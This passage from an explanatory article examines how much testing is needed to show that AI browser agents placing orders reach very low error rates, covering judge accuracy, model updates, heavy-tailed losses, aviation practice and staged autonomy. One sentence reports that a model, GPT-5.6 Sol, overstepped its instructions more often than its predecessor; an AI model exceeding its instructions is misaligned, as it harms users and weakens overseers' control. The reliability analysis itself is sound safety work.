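To pass such a test reliably, an agent must err much less often than the claimed rate. An agent that errs on average once in 30,000 orders meets a claimed rate of one in 10,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 orders without an error. For a 95% chance, it would have to err less than once in about 600,000 orders. If it makes one error during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 orders in total to support the same claim.

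Testing an agent also requires detecting its errors. If a judge were as accurate as Opus 4.8 was across all the OSReward runs, it would miss 11% of failures, which raises the number of runs needed to about 34,000. It would also wrongly reject 9% of the good runs, so people would have to review about 3,000 rejected runs to establish that they were faultless.

Independence is harder to achieve. A tester might run 300 different tasks 100 times each, for a total of 30,000 runs. But if the agent always fails on certain tasks and always succeeds on the others, the test contains only 300 independent observations and supports a claim of one error in 100, not one in 10,000. The tasks must also resemble what users ask for, how they phrase it, and the sites they use. Buying 30,000 real tickets at 430 dollars each would cost almost 13 million dollars before refunds, so most testers would have to use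 copies of websites, and their results might not hold on the real ones.

### Evidence that expires

A test shows only how the agent performed when the agent and the websites were as they were at the time. Pan and colleagues write that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions, and evidence, which is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. A developer who changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a policy has to document the change and retest whatever it affects.

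OpenAI has recently updated its models about every two or three months, from GPT-5.5 in April to GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September. At 1,000 runs a day, the test for an error rate below one in 10,000 could be finished in that time. The test for one in 100,000 would take 300 days, so the model would be out of date before the test ended. Results from the previous model can't simply count towards the new one's total, because a new model can be worse in some respects. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5. An agent that remembers its user's past orders can also change without an update.

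A developer can keep an old model in service but can't stop an airline from redesigning its payment page. Suppose an agent errs on one in 10,000 orders when a page looks as it did in testing, but on 5% of orders when the page has just changed. If 1% of orders involve a changed page, the overall error rate is about six in 10,000, six times the rate in testing.

### A few errors can cause most of the loss

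Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. They warn that severity is often heavy-tailed in AI agents, meaning most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 orders. In 99 of them, the user loses ten dollars in return postage. In the remaining one, the agent sells the wrong shares and loses 50,000 dollars. The average loss is about $5.10 per order, and that one error accounts for 98% of it. A test of 1,000 orders has about a 90% chance of missing that error. If it did, the measured average loss would be around ten cents per order.

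The average loss is therefore much harder to measure than the error rate, and a low error rate is not very reassuring if nobody knows how much the worst error could cost. Limiting the damage is easier. Capping every loss at 500 dollars would reduce the average in this example to about 15 cents per order, even if the agent still made all 100 errors. The cap would also make testing more informative, because no rare error could cost more than that.

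### How aviation and industry meet stricter targets

Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite SIL 4, an industrial safety level that they say requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000.

Demonstrating the FAA's target through testing alone would take three billion faultless flight hours, by the rule of three. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 300 years. Engineers therefore rely heavily on the system's design and on analysis of how its parts can fail. The FAA requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, so the same input always produces the same behaviour. It also requires tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

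Redundancy reduces the risk further. If three backup systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each system separately for a few thousand hours, but they also have to show that a single cause won't disable all three.

This last condition is hard to meet with language models because they often make the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model tended to fail together.

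### Which methods work on open websites?

| Method | Use for a browser agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | Keep the same model, prompts and harness after testing | The websites still change |
| Restricted conditions | Buy only from tested shops and below a set price | The user can't shop elsewhere |
| Redundancy | Combine a model with a rule in code | Both may depend on the same misread page |
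| Stress testing | Add faults to copies of websites | Testers must think of the faults |
| Failure analysis | List what could go wrong at each step | An unfamiliar site may fail in a new way |
| Field monitoring | Count errors per order in real use | Users don't notice or report every error |

Restricting the conditions under which an agent works probably helps most. A developer could test an agent thoroughly at five shops and let it buy only there. If a payment page no longer matched the tested version, the harness would stop the agent and hand the order to the user until someone had repeated the tests. The agent would then work under tested conditions, but like an agent with restricted tools, it would be useful for far fewer purchases.

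Stress testing can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a shop's server silently loses one order in 1,000. A tester would need 300,000 ordinary runs to see this fault about 300 times, but can cause it in every run on a copy of the site. If the agent handles 300 such runs correctly, its error rate under this fault is probably below 1%, so the fault contributes fewer than one wrong order in 100,000. This calculation requires knowing how often the fault occurs on real sites, and it doesn't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

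Pan and colleagues recommend that developers write down a system's intended function, operating conditions, evidence and limits before giving it more autonomy. Early use should be limited to tasks that a person confirms, and irreversible actions should stay behind controls until those controls have been shown to work in real use. A shopping agent could start by preparing orders for approval, then buy cheap, returnable goods by itself, and be allowed to buy non-refundable tickets only after a long record of correct orders.

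Such a record has to include the number of orders as well as the number of errors. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the irregular timing of the events, the researchers couldn't distinguish the fall from no change.

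AI agents have no comparable public record. Pan and colleagues found that existing collections of incidents describe what went wrong but not how often the agents were used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Companies that run shopping agents know how many orders the agents place, but often only the user knows that an order was wrong. Returns and disputed payments would give a rough count of wrong orders, but it would include correct orders that users regretted and leave out wrong ones they kept.
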